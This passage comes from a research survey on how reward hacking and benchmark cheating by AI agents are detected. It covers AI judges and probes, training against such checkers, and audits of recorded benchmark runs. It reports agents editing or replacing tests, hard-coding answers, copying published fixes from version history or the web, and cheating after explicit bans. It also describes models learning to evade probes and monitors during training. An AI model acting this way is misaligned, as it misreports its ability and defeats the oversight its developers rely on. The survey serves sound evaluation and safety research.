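Critics guided by the task alone did better in three of the four comparisons. This fits the TRACE finding that judges are too easily swayed by an agent's account, but the differences are small and the study used only about 30 tasks from each benchmark. The benefit of a separate critic is clearer. In one case, an agent wrote a pattern to find dates in a log, tested it, and declared the work finished. The critic then tried a line with the date before the network address and found that the pattern missed the date, and the agent fixed the fault.

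Critics increased the total cost by at most 25%, while telling the agent that its work was rejected and making it continue added 48% to 76%. The study measured whether the work improved, not whether critics caught gaming. A critic that tests new cases should expose hard-coded answers much as held-out tests do, but it would need the transcript to notice a pasted fix.

Giving a judge a reference solution also helps, as CAISI found with its reviewers. Honest transcripts in a TRACE group may help similarly, by showing the judge what legitimate work looks like. But a legitimate solution can differ from the reference, so the judge needs an explicit instruction not to treat every difference as suspicious.

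### Testing whether form or content earned the score

When the metric is an AI judge's score, an agent can raise it with impressive formatting. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) looks for this by changing an output's form and content separately.

Their method first makes five versions with different formatting and the same meaning, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headings. It then makes five versions that keep the formatting but paraphrase or condense the content. For each group, it calculates how far the average score falls below the original score. The share of the fall that comes from form is

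G = fall from changing form ÷ (fall from changing form + fall from changing content).

Suppose the delivery agent's report on its repair scores 8 out of 10. Its score averages 5 when the formatting is changed and 7 when the content is changed. These are drops of 3 points and 1 point, so G = 3/4, or 0.75. This exceeds the researchers' threshold of 0.6, so the method flags the report.

The formula can fail when changing the content raises the score. In one published example of gaming, changing the form lowered the score by 0.31 and changing the content raised it by 0.12. G is then 0.31/0.19, or about 1.6, although Akter and colleagues state that it lies between 0 and 1. The method still flags that output. But if the content change had raised the score by 0.35, G would have been negative and the output would have passed, even though its score depended just as much on form.

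*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) reported 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall for a set of six detectors, tested on 2,156 labelled episodes from games and simulated control tasks. The detectors looked for signs such as impossible scores and unusual sequences of actions. The 2026 version of the paper, however, attributes the same two figures to its stress-test framework in those environments.

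For language models, the 2026 version reports 74.2% precision and 78.6% recall on 1,200 labelled cases, figures that match the best of eight combinations of task and judge. The eight average about 72% precision and 76% recall, and a separate analysis of the full set of detectors gives 71.7% and 75.2%. These lower figures are a better guide to what a user should expect.

Used alone, the stress test caught 76% of gaming that depended on format, the kind it targets, but only 11% to 18% of gaming that did not, such as invented citations, flattery and confident falsehoods. Another detector in the set, which checks for judges' scores drifting away from human ratings, caught 67% to 71% of the cases that did not depend on format. Neither detector is designed to catch an edited test file or a pasted fix.

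Akter and colleagues also tried an adaptive threshold, set at the 90th percentile of recent values. F1 fell only slightly, from 0.734 with the fixed threshold to 0.726. The small drop is encouraging, but it is puzzling that F1 stayed so high. This threshold flags about 10% of outputs, while people had labelled about 17% as gamed, so it could reach that F1 alone only if almost every flag were correct. Other detectors in the set may have added more flags.

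### Disputed labels

All these scores treat human labels as correct, but people disagree about what counts as gaming. TRACE includes hard-coded answers, while MALT puts them in a miscellaneous group because METR thinks they may matter less than attempts to bypass the scoring. TRACE also includes using a compiler's error messages to work out a solution, which many programmers would call debugging, and writing needlessly slow code, which many would call bad work. Deshpande and colleagues count it as an error when a judge labels a poor solution weak engineering rather than gaming, but the judge may sometimes be right.

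METR acknowledges that its labels can be "up to interpretation", because they cover attempts as well as successes. Rosset and colleagues measured this kind of disagreement with kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Their outside annotators reached 0.53 to 0.57 on whether the agent had succeeded, but only 0.36 to 0.45 on how well it had worked. When the annotators saw the AI judge's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. The judge had pointed out failures they had missed, although some annotators may just have deferred to it. Rosset and colleagues also re-examined 30 runs that another benchmark's annotators had labelled successful, and considered eight to be failures.

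TRACE's engineers agreed more often, with a kappa of 0.78 on whether a transcript contained gaming. But a model had written those transcripts to illustrate particular kinds of gaming, and the engineers rejected more of the drafts in subjective categories, so the benchmark probably has fewer borderline cases than real work.

More detailed instructions may not settle the disagreements correctly. When Rhodes gave models a longer guide to which requirements a fixed check can decide, the models went from disagreeing to agreeing unanimously on 71 requirements from regulatory texts. Their answers were right for only 57.7% of these, while answering "a fixed check can decide it" every time would have been right for 74.6%.

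Labels of what an agent intended are especially unreliable. Suppose the delivery agent makes a change that stops one of the tests from working. If it writes in its reasoning that this will hide the fault, almost everyone will call the change gaming. Without that sentence, the same change could be a mistake, and labellers may not be able to tell which from the code alone. An agent that learns to leave out such sentences, for example because a judge penalised them during training, will produce the cases on which labellers disagree.

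The tests still have some value despite this objection, but a difference of a few points between two judges doesn't reliably rank them. Larger effects are harder to explain away, such as the fall in accepted failures from 26% to 8% when Rosset and colleagues changed the judge's design but kept the same model. Labellers can also avoid part of the problem by recording what the agent did separately from what it knew. Luo and colleagues' two labellers agreed less often once they also had to identify deliberate violations.

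## Training experiments: when the check becomes part of the reward

Tests on labelled transcripts measure a checker on outputs that already exist. In training, the checker's verdicts change the model, and so its outputs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in the checkers used for training, and almost all the error rates it collected came from fixed sets of outputs. Such rates may be a poor guide to how a checker performs once a model trains against it.

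Wong and colleagues measured the difference. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in three environments whose rewards each had a flaw:

| Environment | Intended task | Flaw in the reward | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Solve programming problems | The model's code can replace the tests | Passing its own tests but not the real ones |
| Medical chat | Match a physician's answer | Half credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion | Agreeing with the wrong suggestion |
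| Biographies | Write an accurate, detailed paragraph | Detail counts double | Giving many facts, few of them true |

Nobody told the model to game the reward or showed it examples. The researchers ran each set-up ten times, mainly varying the order of the problems. Without a checker, the model ended up gaming the reward in all ten coding runs.

They then subtracted a penalty, as large as the reward for a correct answer, whenever a checker flagged an output. One checker was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. It was trained on examples of deception unrelated to the coding task. The other was an AI judge, Qwen3 235B, which received a general description of gaming but no hint about the loophole. At thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate on validation data, the probe was 76% accurate on a separate set of coding answers, with 51% recall and a 9.6% false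 positive rate. The judge was 86% accurate, with 67% recall and a 3.5% false positive rate.

With either penalty, the model was still gaming at the end of most coding runs, because it had learned to produce outputs that the checkers missed. The judge's accuracy fell by 43% in the first three runs that used it.

### Why random errors do less harm

Wong and colleagues also simulated checkers by randomly flipping 10%, 30% or 50% of the true labels. The simulated checkers with 90% and 70% accuracy matched or outperformed real checkers of equal or higher accuracy, both at preventing gaming and preserving the model's coding ability.

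The proposed explanation is that random errors give the agent no pattern to learn. If a checker that errs at random misses one gamed answer, it is no more likely to miss a similar one next time. A real checker will probably miss the similar answer too, so training reinforces that kind of answer.

The researchers also compared what gaming and honest work earn in the coding environment, where a passing solution earns 3 points and code that compiles earns 0.5. With a 90% accurate checker, a gamed answer collects both rewards but loses 3 points nine times out of ten:

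3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8.

An honest attempt succeeded about 35% of the time at the stage when gaming usually took hold, and the checker wrongly penalises one honest attempt in ten:

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

Honest work therefore pays better. The same arithmetic gives a general condition for these rewards, which is that honest work pays better if

recall − false positive rate > 1 − share of honest attempts that succeed.

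At a 35% success rate, the left side must exceed 65 percentage points. The simulated 90% checker reaches 80. Before training, the real judge reached about 64 and the probe about 41, so gaming already earned slightly more reward than not gaming under the judge and much more under the probe. The simulated 70% checker reaches only 40, so gaming earns more there too. The real checkers failed in most runs, so matching them was not a demanding test.

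Higher recall may explain part of the simulated checker's advantage in this comparison. Flipping 10% of labels at random gives a checker 90% recall, well above the real judge's 67%. But the difference in recall cannot explain why the judge's accuracy fell during training, which could not happen to the simulated checkers.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of patterned errors more directly. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimals, using an exact checker with errors deliberately added. Moderate random errors mostly delayed learning, as did patterned rejections of correct answers. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

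Patterned acceptance of wrong answers did lasting damage. In one experiment the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word. Gupta and Joshi give the final scores as 85.6% correct with the exact checker, 64.3% when it accepted one such word, and 0.6% when it accepted another. Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage:

C(t) = average true advantage of the outputs that contain t.

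The true advantage of an output is how far its correct reward is above the average for the same problem, measured in standard deviations. The less harmful of the two words tended to accompany careful working, so C(t) was positive and correctness only stopped rising. The other word accompanied a style of answer that was usually wrong, and rewarding it destroyed the model's ability to do the task. A harmful pattern that was rare at the start tended to die out, because correct answers outcompeted it.

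A checker with a lower initial error rate did not always give better training results. One version accepted near misses on either side of the right answer, and learning stalled. Another version accepted them on only one side, which removed about half of these errors but gave worse results, probably because it pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

Random errors also do harm. Suppose a checker accepts wrong outputs with probability a and rejects correct ones with probability b. A correct output then earns 1 − a − b more than a wrong one on average. Random errors shrink this gap and slow learning, but correct outputs still earn more on average as long as a + b < 1. In one study that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, flipping the rewards for 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final maths score only from 75.9% to 72.0%. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, although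 the formula predicts only slower learning.

Real checkers can also beat simulated ones that make random errors, if they are trained on the right examples. In the earlier pilot by Wong's team, *Steering RL Training* (2025), a probe that was only 80% accurate during training prevented gaming in all three runs, while a simulated 90% checker failed in one run of three. That probe and the one that suppressed gaming in the later study were both trained on examples of the loophole itself, which a developer would not have for an unknown loophole.

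### Changes that reduced gaming

Models trained against a more capable judge solved more test problems. Those trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4%, compared with 12.7% for those trained against the less capable Qwen3 235B, even though the two judges were almost equally accurate before training, at about 85% and 86% respectively. Letting the judge reason before its verdict made Qwen3 235B more accurate at the end of training but GLM 5.1 less accurate.

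Stronger penalties and lower thresholds reduced gaming but increased the incentive to evade the checker. When the penalty rose with the probe's score and was given double weight, 40% of runs ended with the model giving worthless answers that avoided the penalty.

Wong and colleagues also tried screening, which drops flagged outputs from training instead of penalising them. Screening with the probe prevented the model's internal activity from shifting to evade detection, but some runs still ended in gaming. Even screening with perfect labels failed in four runs out of ten. The labels counted an output as gamed only if it replaced the tests and failed the real ones, so training continued to reinforce correct solutions that also replaced the tests. The model replaced the tests more and more often until it stopped solving the problems. A developer who screens outputs should therefore drop every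 attempt to tamper with the tests, including those that didn't affect the result.

Easier problems reduced gaming even without a checker. They raised the model's initial success rate from 20% to 49%, and the share of unmonitored runs that ended in gaming fell from 100% to 60%. When gaming occurred, it began about 70 training steps later on average. Doubling the length of training hardly changed the results, so the easier problems did not merely delay gaming. This fits the condition above, because honest attempts earn more when more of them succeed.

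In the other two environments, the researchers combined easier problems with a lower threshold, and with a stronger judge or, for the probe, screening. These are the changes compared with training without a checker:

| Environment | Checker | Change in gaming rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Probe | −22.4 |
| Medical chat | AI judge | −23.2 |
| Biographies | Probe | −9 |
| Biographies | AI judge | −86.2 |

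Both medical results match the rate of a model trained without the loophole, with little or no loss of medical accuracy. The biography probe did badly because it caught only about 30% of the gaming that emerged in training, compared with 68% on its test data. Easier problems and screening made its results slightly worse.

The successful medical probe had a false positive rate of 48%. That is far too high for measuring gaming, but the probe still worked as a training signal, so a threshold that suits training may be unsuitable for evaluation.

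### When the alarm goes quiet

A fall in alarms during training can mean that gaming has stopped or that the checker no longer detects it. According to Wong and colleagues, Baker and colleagues reported in 2025 that penalising signs of gaming in a model's stated reasoning can hide the gaming without stopping it.

*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* shows that a monitor can fail completely. The researchers built several monitors of internal activity for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, before it had learned to game its coding tests. They then trained the model for 720 steps. In some runs, outputs flagged by the monitors earned less reward. In others, a direct penalty adjusted the model's parameters to lower the monitor's score. Such a penalty can lower the score of a gamed output without making the model less likely to produce it.

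After training with direct penalties, the researchers fed the model 553 old responses, 278 of them gamed. None of the four monitors raised an alarm on any response in any of its three runs. For one monitor, the researchers also reported the AUROC, which measures how well its scores separated gamed tokens from honest ones (tokens are the small pieces of text a model reads and writes). The AUROC was still 0.992 to 0.993, but the scores had fallen too far to trigger the alarm. Gaming had returned in all three runs with this monitor.

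A lower threshold could therefore make the monitor useful again, and an adaptive threshold would fall automatically while the monitor flagged nothing. The researchers suggest recalibration but have not tested it. The evidence covers one monitor and old responses, and new kinds of gaming might score differently. A developer would need newly labelled outputs to set the threshold and check whether it catches current gaming.

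If a probe's score no longer separates the two groups, a new threshold cannot help, but a new probe might. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on number puzzles with a forbidden file that contained the target. Within ten updates of ordinary training, the model was opening the file in every run. Penalties based on its internal activity almost eliminated this. But when the penalty acted directly through the probe's score, the probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on forbidden and permitted actions) fell from 0.98 to 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing. A new probe of the same type, fitted to the trained model, reached 0.97 to 0.98.

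Fel and colleagues recommend checking whether a detector is outdated or the information it relied on has disappeared. If refitting the same type of probe fails, a developer can try a more flexible probe, another layer of the model, or a separate model that reads the outputs. Each step needs labelled examples, and success with a separate model does not show that the first model's internal activity is still readable.

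Penalties applied only through the reward did less damage in both studies. The gpt-oss-20b monitors still flagged nearly all the old gamed responses, and the original probe for the number puzzles kept a balanced accuracy of 0.87 to 0.90. But Wong and colleagues found that reward penalties could also make a probe unreliable. Their probe missed about half the gaming from the start, so gaming survived and training continued to favour outputs with low probe scores. This may explain the difference, but not in every case. In one of their runs, the model never gamed the task, yet the probe's recall on known gamed answers fell from 89% to 48%. A developer watching only the outputs and the alarm rate would not have noticed this drop. The probe had initially flagged about 60% of the model's outputs, all of them wrongly, so the model could still increase its reward by lowering its probe scores.

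### Keeping a check out of training

The essay *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues for using some checks only to validate a finished model. It compares two ways of finding a French speaker. One is to ask passers-by to translate a phrase, since the first to succeed will probably speak French. The other is to put up a poster offering a million pounds for the translation, but then people who speak no French will look it up. Training against a check is like putting up the poster, because it gives the model a reason to pass by any available means.

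The essay also considers the objection that a weak check achieves little even when nobody trains on it. Keeping a check out of training preserves its accuracy but does not improve it. If 1% of models are trustworthy and these are twice as likely to pass as the others, only about 2% of the models that pass will be trustworthy. If half of all models are trustworthy, the same check raises the share to two thirds.

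A reserved check must also fail in different ways from the one used in training. Wong and colleagues gave outputs from three of their runs to three AI judges not used in training. The training judge's accuracy had fallen by 43%, and the other judges' accuracy fell by 34%, 33% and 30%. The margins of error are wide, but a second language model clearly did not provide an independent check. The delivery company would do better to train with an AI judge and reserve held-out tests and audits. These add evidence about correctness that Moya and colleagues proved the training record cannot supply.

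If developers keep their best check out of training, it cannot improve the model. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the essay, argues that some checks belong in training and others in reserve. Egashira and colleagues found that when a faulty checker only stalled learning, using the exact checker at one step in ten mostly repaired the damage, but when the faulty checker caused collapse, they had to use the exact one at every second step. A developer with a limited budget for audits could use most audits to correct training and keep a random sample whose results never affect the model.

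That sample also loses its independence if the developer keeps retraining until the model passes. If each gamed version independently has a 10% chance of passing the reserved check, at least one of ten will pass about 65% of the time. A developer should record how many versions failed before one passed, and use fresh audits for the final decision.

It is uncertain how well these lessons apply to leading models. The models studied are small, and the researchers knew the loopholes in advance, which let them count the gaming but made the problem simpler than it would be in practice. Most runs also lasted only a few hundred steps, which can be misleading. In the gpt-oss-20b experiments, the direct penalty kept gaming low for roughly the first 300 steps but later failed in all three runs, so the penalty would have looked successful in a shorter experiment.

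## Audits of recorded benchmark runs

In the training experiments, the researchers already knew about the loopholes. Any loopholes in an ordinary benchmark are accidental, so an auditor has to work out from the transcripts of past runs whether agents found them. An auditor who shows that a particular pass was unearned can correct the published score, but the remaining passes may still include unearned ones that the auditor missed.

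In one of the more thorough audits, Luo and colleagues at the data company Scale AI examined 3,810 passing transcripts from five benchmarks.

### Two judges with opposite jobs

The pipeline consists of a fixed scan, two AI judges and a third model that settles disagreements. It counts a pass as legitimate unless the transcript contains evidence against it. If an agent has looked at the code's version history, the scan also compares what the agent saw there with what it submitted. In one case, the two shared 78% of their variable and function names.

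The first judge labels the pass legitimate, unearned, or an unearned violation (deliberate gaming). The second judge argues the opposite side. It looks for a violation in a pass labeled legitimate without seeing the first verdict, but it sees both the verdict and the reasoning when it challenges an unearned label.

Hiding a favourable verdict from the second judge is a sensible precaution. Rosset and colleagues' human annotators often changed their minds after reading an AI judge's reasoning, and a second AI judge might defer in the same way.

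### What makes an unearned pass a violation

Luo and colleagues count a run as a violation only if there is evidence of a mechanism, of intent and of relevance to the grade. In one case, an agent had to write tests for an existing program. It found the project's own version of the test file online, asked for the text "verbatim", and submitted a copy. Fetching the file was the mechanism, the request for the exact text indicates intent, and the copied details in the submission connect the act to the grade.

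Another agent wrote all seven requested tests, and they worked, but it put them in a new file when the grading criteria required an existing one. The benchmark gave it full credit anyway. The pass was unearned, but nothing suggests that the agent was exploiting the grader, so Luo and colleagues treat this as a weakness in the benchmark.

Some of the labels are debatable. One agent, answering a question about malaria, used the start date of an Ebola study after noting that a different study was the one about malaria. The pipeline labeled this a violation, though it looks more like carelessness. Another agent, whose program had to reproduce an image, compared its output with the reference and then added a correction for a single row of pixels. This raised the similarity score from 0.988 to 0.994, above the required 0.99. The pipeline labeled the pass unearned but not a violation, although the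 correction closely resembles hard-coding.

### Rates that rose and then fell

The highest rates came from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real public software, for which solutions have already been published. The table compares models from the same developer. In each group, the results for the older models cover the tasks that all of them passed, and the results for the newest model cover only the tasks in that set that it also passed.

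| Model | Tasks compared | Tasks with a violation | Rate (95% interval) | Other unearned passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 | 24% (15–38%) | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 | 73% (60–84%) | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 | 11% (4–25%) | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2 | 2% (1–7%) | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 | 68% (59–76%) | 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 0% (0–4%) | 4% |

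The rise in gaming from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 may be steeper than the measured rates suggest, because Opus 4.7 had three attempts at each task and Fable 5 had one, and a task counted as gamed if any passing attempt contained a violation. If Opus 4.7 gamed about 9% of its attempts independently and all three attempts at each task passed, about 24% of tasks would count as gamed.

The later fall in the violation rate is too large for the choice of tasks to explain. An agent that stops copying solutions may fail some tasks, which then drop out of the comparison. This happened with Fable 5.1, as Fable 5 had gamed 12 of the 13 tasks that Fable 5.1 failed. But on the 36 tasks that both passed, the violation rate was still 67% for Fable 5 and 11% for Fable 5.1.

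Even so, Luo and colleagues do not attribute the fall to better alignment, meaning a greater inclination to do what people intend. Most of the fall was in one kind of violation, the unauthorised use of reference solutions and similar material, often from the code's version history. Across the five benchmarks, such cases fell from 33 to 7 between the two Fable models and from 84 to 1 between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The runs came from separate evaluations with different access to version history and the internet, so a change of settings could have removed the opportunity to copy.

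The models may well have improved too. Gray Swan's separate tests also found a very low rate of cheating for a later Astra model. Running old and new models in identical environments would be a much better way to test whether the models improved.

The audit changes which model looks better. Fable 5 passed 52 of its 70 tasks, and Fable 5.1 passed 36. Excluding tasks with violations, Fable 5 passed 13 and Fable 5.1 passed 32.

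Faults in the benchmark may also have raised the rates. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. If a task's tests require something the instructions don't mention, copying the published solution may be the only way to pass.

### How far to trust the verdicts

The evidence that the pipeline is accurate is thin. Two of the researchers labelled only 39 transcripts, about 1% of the total. They agreed on 31 labels, and a pipeline that got 9% of such cases wrong would still have about a 5% chance of matching all 31.

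The sample also contained hardly any runs that both people considered honest. Their kappa for choosing between "legitimate" and "unearned" was only 0.25. Together with the other published agreement figures, this implies that the stricter person called one pass legitimate and the other called six. The test therefore provides almost no information about how often the pipeline flags an honest agent.

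The low rates on other benchmarks are some evidence that the pipeline does not often flag honest agents. On MCP Atlas, which tests how well agents use online tools, it found no violations by Claude Opus 4.8 or Fable 5 in 295 tasks. If false positives were common, it would probably have flagged some of those tasks.

### Searching an archive for rare cases

*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (CAISI, 2025) describes a search of old transcripts from several benchmarks, where successful gaming was much rarer. Three AI models read each transcript alongside a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, examples of what to flag and ignore, and the intended solution. Each model rated its confidence in any suspected cheating from 1 to 10 and listed the relevant messages so that a person could find them quickly. CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5,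 and people confirmed every case in which the cheating succeeded.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains how the team developed this tool. The team started with oversensitive AI reviewers that used very simple criteria, such as flagging every internet search or every successful solution that differed from the expected one. Staff read the flagged runs, refined the criteria and stored their own verdicts to test later versions of the tool on the same cases. When the AI reviewers disagreed, staff looked for an unclear rule and rewrote it.

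Stored verdicts take little effort to use and help catch a new version of the audit that performs worse than the old one. However, they come from runs that some earlier version flagged, so they cannot reveal a kind of gaming that every version has missed.

There were few confirmed cases. Cybench is a set of 40 hacking puzzles in which the agent must break into a system or examine files to find a secret string. GPT-5 succeeded three times by finding a solution online, and o3 did so once. On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice used a later version of the code, and o4-mini passed five times by removing a check or adding code that served only the tests. Hamin and Edelman put these three kinds of case at 0.3%, 0.1% and 0.2% of all runs, respectively, and describe the figures as lower bounds.

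The rate was 4.8% on a private version of CVE-Bench, where agents must attack a server through a specified software flaw. Several models found other ways to cause the required damage, often on the same tasks.

Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models that CAISI examined on Cybench tried to guess at least one secret string, and none guessed correctly. Some agents edited the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but this had no effect because the scoring system restores the tests before running them. The number of successful cheating attempts therefore depends on the benchmark's safeguards as well as the agents' behavior.

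### Telling agents not to cheat

Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), of the security company Dreadnode, counted failed attempts too in *Every Model Cheats*. They gave 22 models web search tools and 23 medium-difficulty puzzles from Cybench. Each model attempted every puzzle under three sets of instructions. The first did not mention cheating, the second asked the agent to solve the puzzle legitimately, and the third listed forbidden actions and warned that any of them would mean automatic failure.

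The team audited all 1,518 transcripts but used only 1,495, because one model took almost no action under the second set of instructions. An AI judge read each transcript first, and the researchers then used a set of rules to search it for suspicious commands and search terms. They added the rules after noticing that the judge missed brief signs of cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages. When the rules flagged something the judge had not, the judge reviewed it again in context, and a person settled the remaining cases.

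| Instructions | Runs with an attempt to cheat | Passes involving cheating | Clean passes, as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of cheating | 33.0% | 78 of 210 (37.1%) | 26.1% |
| Request to solve it legitimately | 18.6% | 30 of 204 (14.7%) | 36.0% |
| List of forbidden actions and warning | 8.5% | 11 of 185 (5.9%) | 34.4% |

All but one of the models cheated when the instructions did not mention cheating. But an agent with a search tool and no rule against using it could reasonably think that looking up a solution was allowed, so the first row is weak evidence of bad intent. The other two rows are more worrying because eight models still had passes that involved cheating after the strictest warning, and in seven runs the agent referred to the ban in its reasoning before breaking it.

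The share of passes involving cheating can overstate the share that cheating produced. For example, a web search that included the name of the original competition counted as cheating, even if the agent found nothing useful and then solved the puzzle itself.

The warning worked much better against web searches than against other methods. Runs with improper searches fell from 161 to 25, while runs in which the agent looked for answers in its own environment rose from 15 to 20. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that the warning redirected some cheating instead of stopping it. The rise is small, but seven models looked for answers in their environment only after the warning.

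Results for single models are unreliable because each model attempted each puzzle only once under each set of instructions. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that a model's total could change by about four puzzles out of 23 by chance. Kouremetis's shorter version of *Every Model Cheats* (2026), posted on the company's site, reports that the instructions backfired on four models. The full paper finds that the increases for those models could easily be noise, which is the safer reading.

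### Comparing many transcripts at once

An auditor who reads transcripts one by one may miss a pattern that runs through many of them. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Stein, Brown and colleagues) introduces Meerkat, a tool that groups similar transcripts. An AI agent then explores the groups, compares transcripts and investigates whatever looks suspicious. On transcripts from *ImpossibleBench*, Meerkat did slightly better than a judge that read each transcript alone. An agent that searched the same transcripts without the groups often did badly.

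Meerkat found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs, or 3.4%. The cases involved 13 puzzles and four models.

Stein and colleagues also found cheating by a developer. The top entry on the public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, scored 81.8%. The developer's software for running the model gave it files of instructions, and for two tasks these clearly contained the exact answers. When the researchers replaced the result of every run that referred to one of these files with the result of the next-best entry using the same model, the score fell to 71.7% and the entry dropped from first place to fourteenth. This may overcorrect, since some of the files might have held only ordinary advice. A judge looking for misbehaviour by the agent could easily miss this kind of cheating, because the agent was following its instructions.

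### What would the agent have scored honestly?

Subtracting the unearned passes does not show what an agent would have scored without looking up solutions, because it might have been able to write some of them itself. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit that allows a rough estimate. Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, had an AI auditor read 731 SWE-Bench Pro transcripts from Claude Opus 4.8 at its "Max" setting, without knowing which runs had passed. The auditor found that the agent had located the published fix online in 57% of runs and taken it from the version history in 9%. The agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful runs.

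Cursor then removed the version history, blocked most internet access and ran the benchmark again. The score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Counting only the 37% of successes without retrieval would have given a score of about 32%, so the agent could apparently solve most of the tasks whose answers it had looked up without doing so.

Dreadnode's study found similar behavior in the same model, Opus 4.8. With no instructions about cheating, the model had 8 clean passes and 11 that involved cheating. When simply asked to work legitimately, it had 20 clean passes and none that involved cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues recommend reporting clean passes as the measure of genuine ability, but that measure can greatly understate what a model can do when shortcuts are available.

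Rerunning a benchmark in a sealed environment also blocks honest uses of the internet, such as reading documentation, so part of the 14-point fall may not be due to gaming. Jain gives no error rate for the auditor. Cursor promotes its own private benchmark as an alternative to public ones, which gives it a reason to find fault with them. But its own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest fall in the study, from 74.7% to 54.0%, which makes the result more credible.

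How an evaluator scores gamed runs can change a result more than twentyfold. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that METR estimated the length of task GPT-5.6 Sol can complete half the time at 11.3 hours when it counted gamed runs as failures, and at more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

Sometimes the score alone gives reason to investigate. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes a model in training at the AI company Poolside. Its SWE-Bench Pro score jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, without a similar jump on other benchmarks. The team soon found that the task environments still contained the code's version history.

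### Why estimates run from 0.3% to 73%

METR's figures vary almost as widely as those from other groups. Luo and colleagues cite its 2025 finding that o3 gamed 30.4% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but only 0.7% on HCAST, a more general set of tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a later assessment in which agents cheated in a substantial share of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people many hours. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an essay on that assessment, puts the share at 16%.

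| Audit | Agents and tasks | What the auditor counted | As a share of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamin and Edelman | Models up to 2025, Cybench | Confirmed success through cheating | All runs | 0.3% |
| METR, 2025 | o3, HCAST | Gaming | All runs | 0.7% |
| Stein and colleagues | Four models implicated, Cybench | Cheating found by Meerkat | Successful runs | 3.4% |
| METR, 2026 | Several models, longest tasks | Cheating | Apparently successful runs | 16% |
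| METR, 2025 | o3, RE-Bench | Gaming | All runs | 30.4% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | 22 models, Cybench, no instructions about cheating | Any sign of cheating | Passing runs | 37.1% |
| Jain | Opus 4.8 Max, SWE-Bench Pro | Retrieving the published fix | Successful runs | 63% |
| Luo and colleagues | Fable 5, SWE-Bench Pro | Deliberate violations | Tasks passed by both older Claude models | 73% |

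A reported cheating rate depends on the agents' instructions and on the denominator, which alone can more than double it. In Dreadnode's runs without instructions about cheating, 78 passes involved cheating, which is 37.1% of the 210 passes but 15.4% of all 506 runs. With the same models and puzzles under the strictest instructions, 11 passes involved cheating, or 2.2% of all runs in that condition.

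Definitions of cheating differ just as much. The definition in CAISI's *Background* includes innocent shortcuts, but Luo and colleagues do not count them as violations, which should give lower rates. GPT-5.1 Codex's rate on SWE-Bench Pro was 2% under that strict definition, but 30% with its other unearned passes included. Fable 5's 73% is more striking because it comes from one of the stricter definitions.

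Violation rates depend even more on what an agent can access. The same pipeline found violations by Fable 5 on 73% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it compared, 10% of those in another coding benchmark, 1.5% of those in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and none in MCP Atlas. The model and the definition of a violation were the same, so the difference must come mostly from the tasks and their environments. METR suggested a similar reason for o3's results, that agents could see the scoring code on RE-Bench.

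Newer models often cheat more when they have the chance. Sealing the environment lowered Opus 4.6's score on SWE-Bench Pro by less than one point and Opus 4.8's by about 14 points. In Dreadnode's study, however, more capable models did not cheat systematically more or less than others.

Instructions explain less of the gap between the Cybench audits than one might expect. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that earlier evaluations may have suppressed cheating by forbidding it, but CAISI acknowledges that its Cybench instructions did not tell models to avoid looking up solutions. CAISI's agents were also older and had to reach the web through general programming tools, while Dreadnode's had dedicated search tools.

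The last difference is how thoroughly the auditor searched. Stein and colleagues varied how much reasoning Meerkat did while it searched for a harmful project split across many innocent-looking requests. With 13 times as much reasoning, the share of searches that ranked the relevant transcripts better than chance rose from 10% to 50%. That problem was harder than finding a copied solution, but the result shows that a brief audit can miss what a longer one would find. GPT-6 Astra's record of no violations in 96 tasks is compatible with a true violation rate of almost 4%, and the rate could be higher if there was gaming that the pipeline cannot recognise.

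## Attacks on benchmarks and tests of repairs

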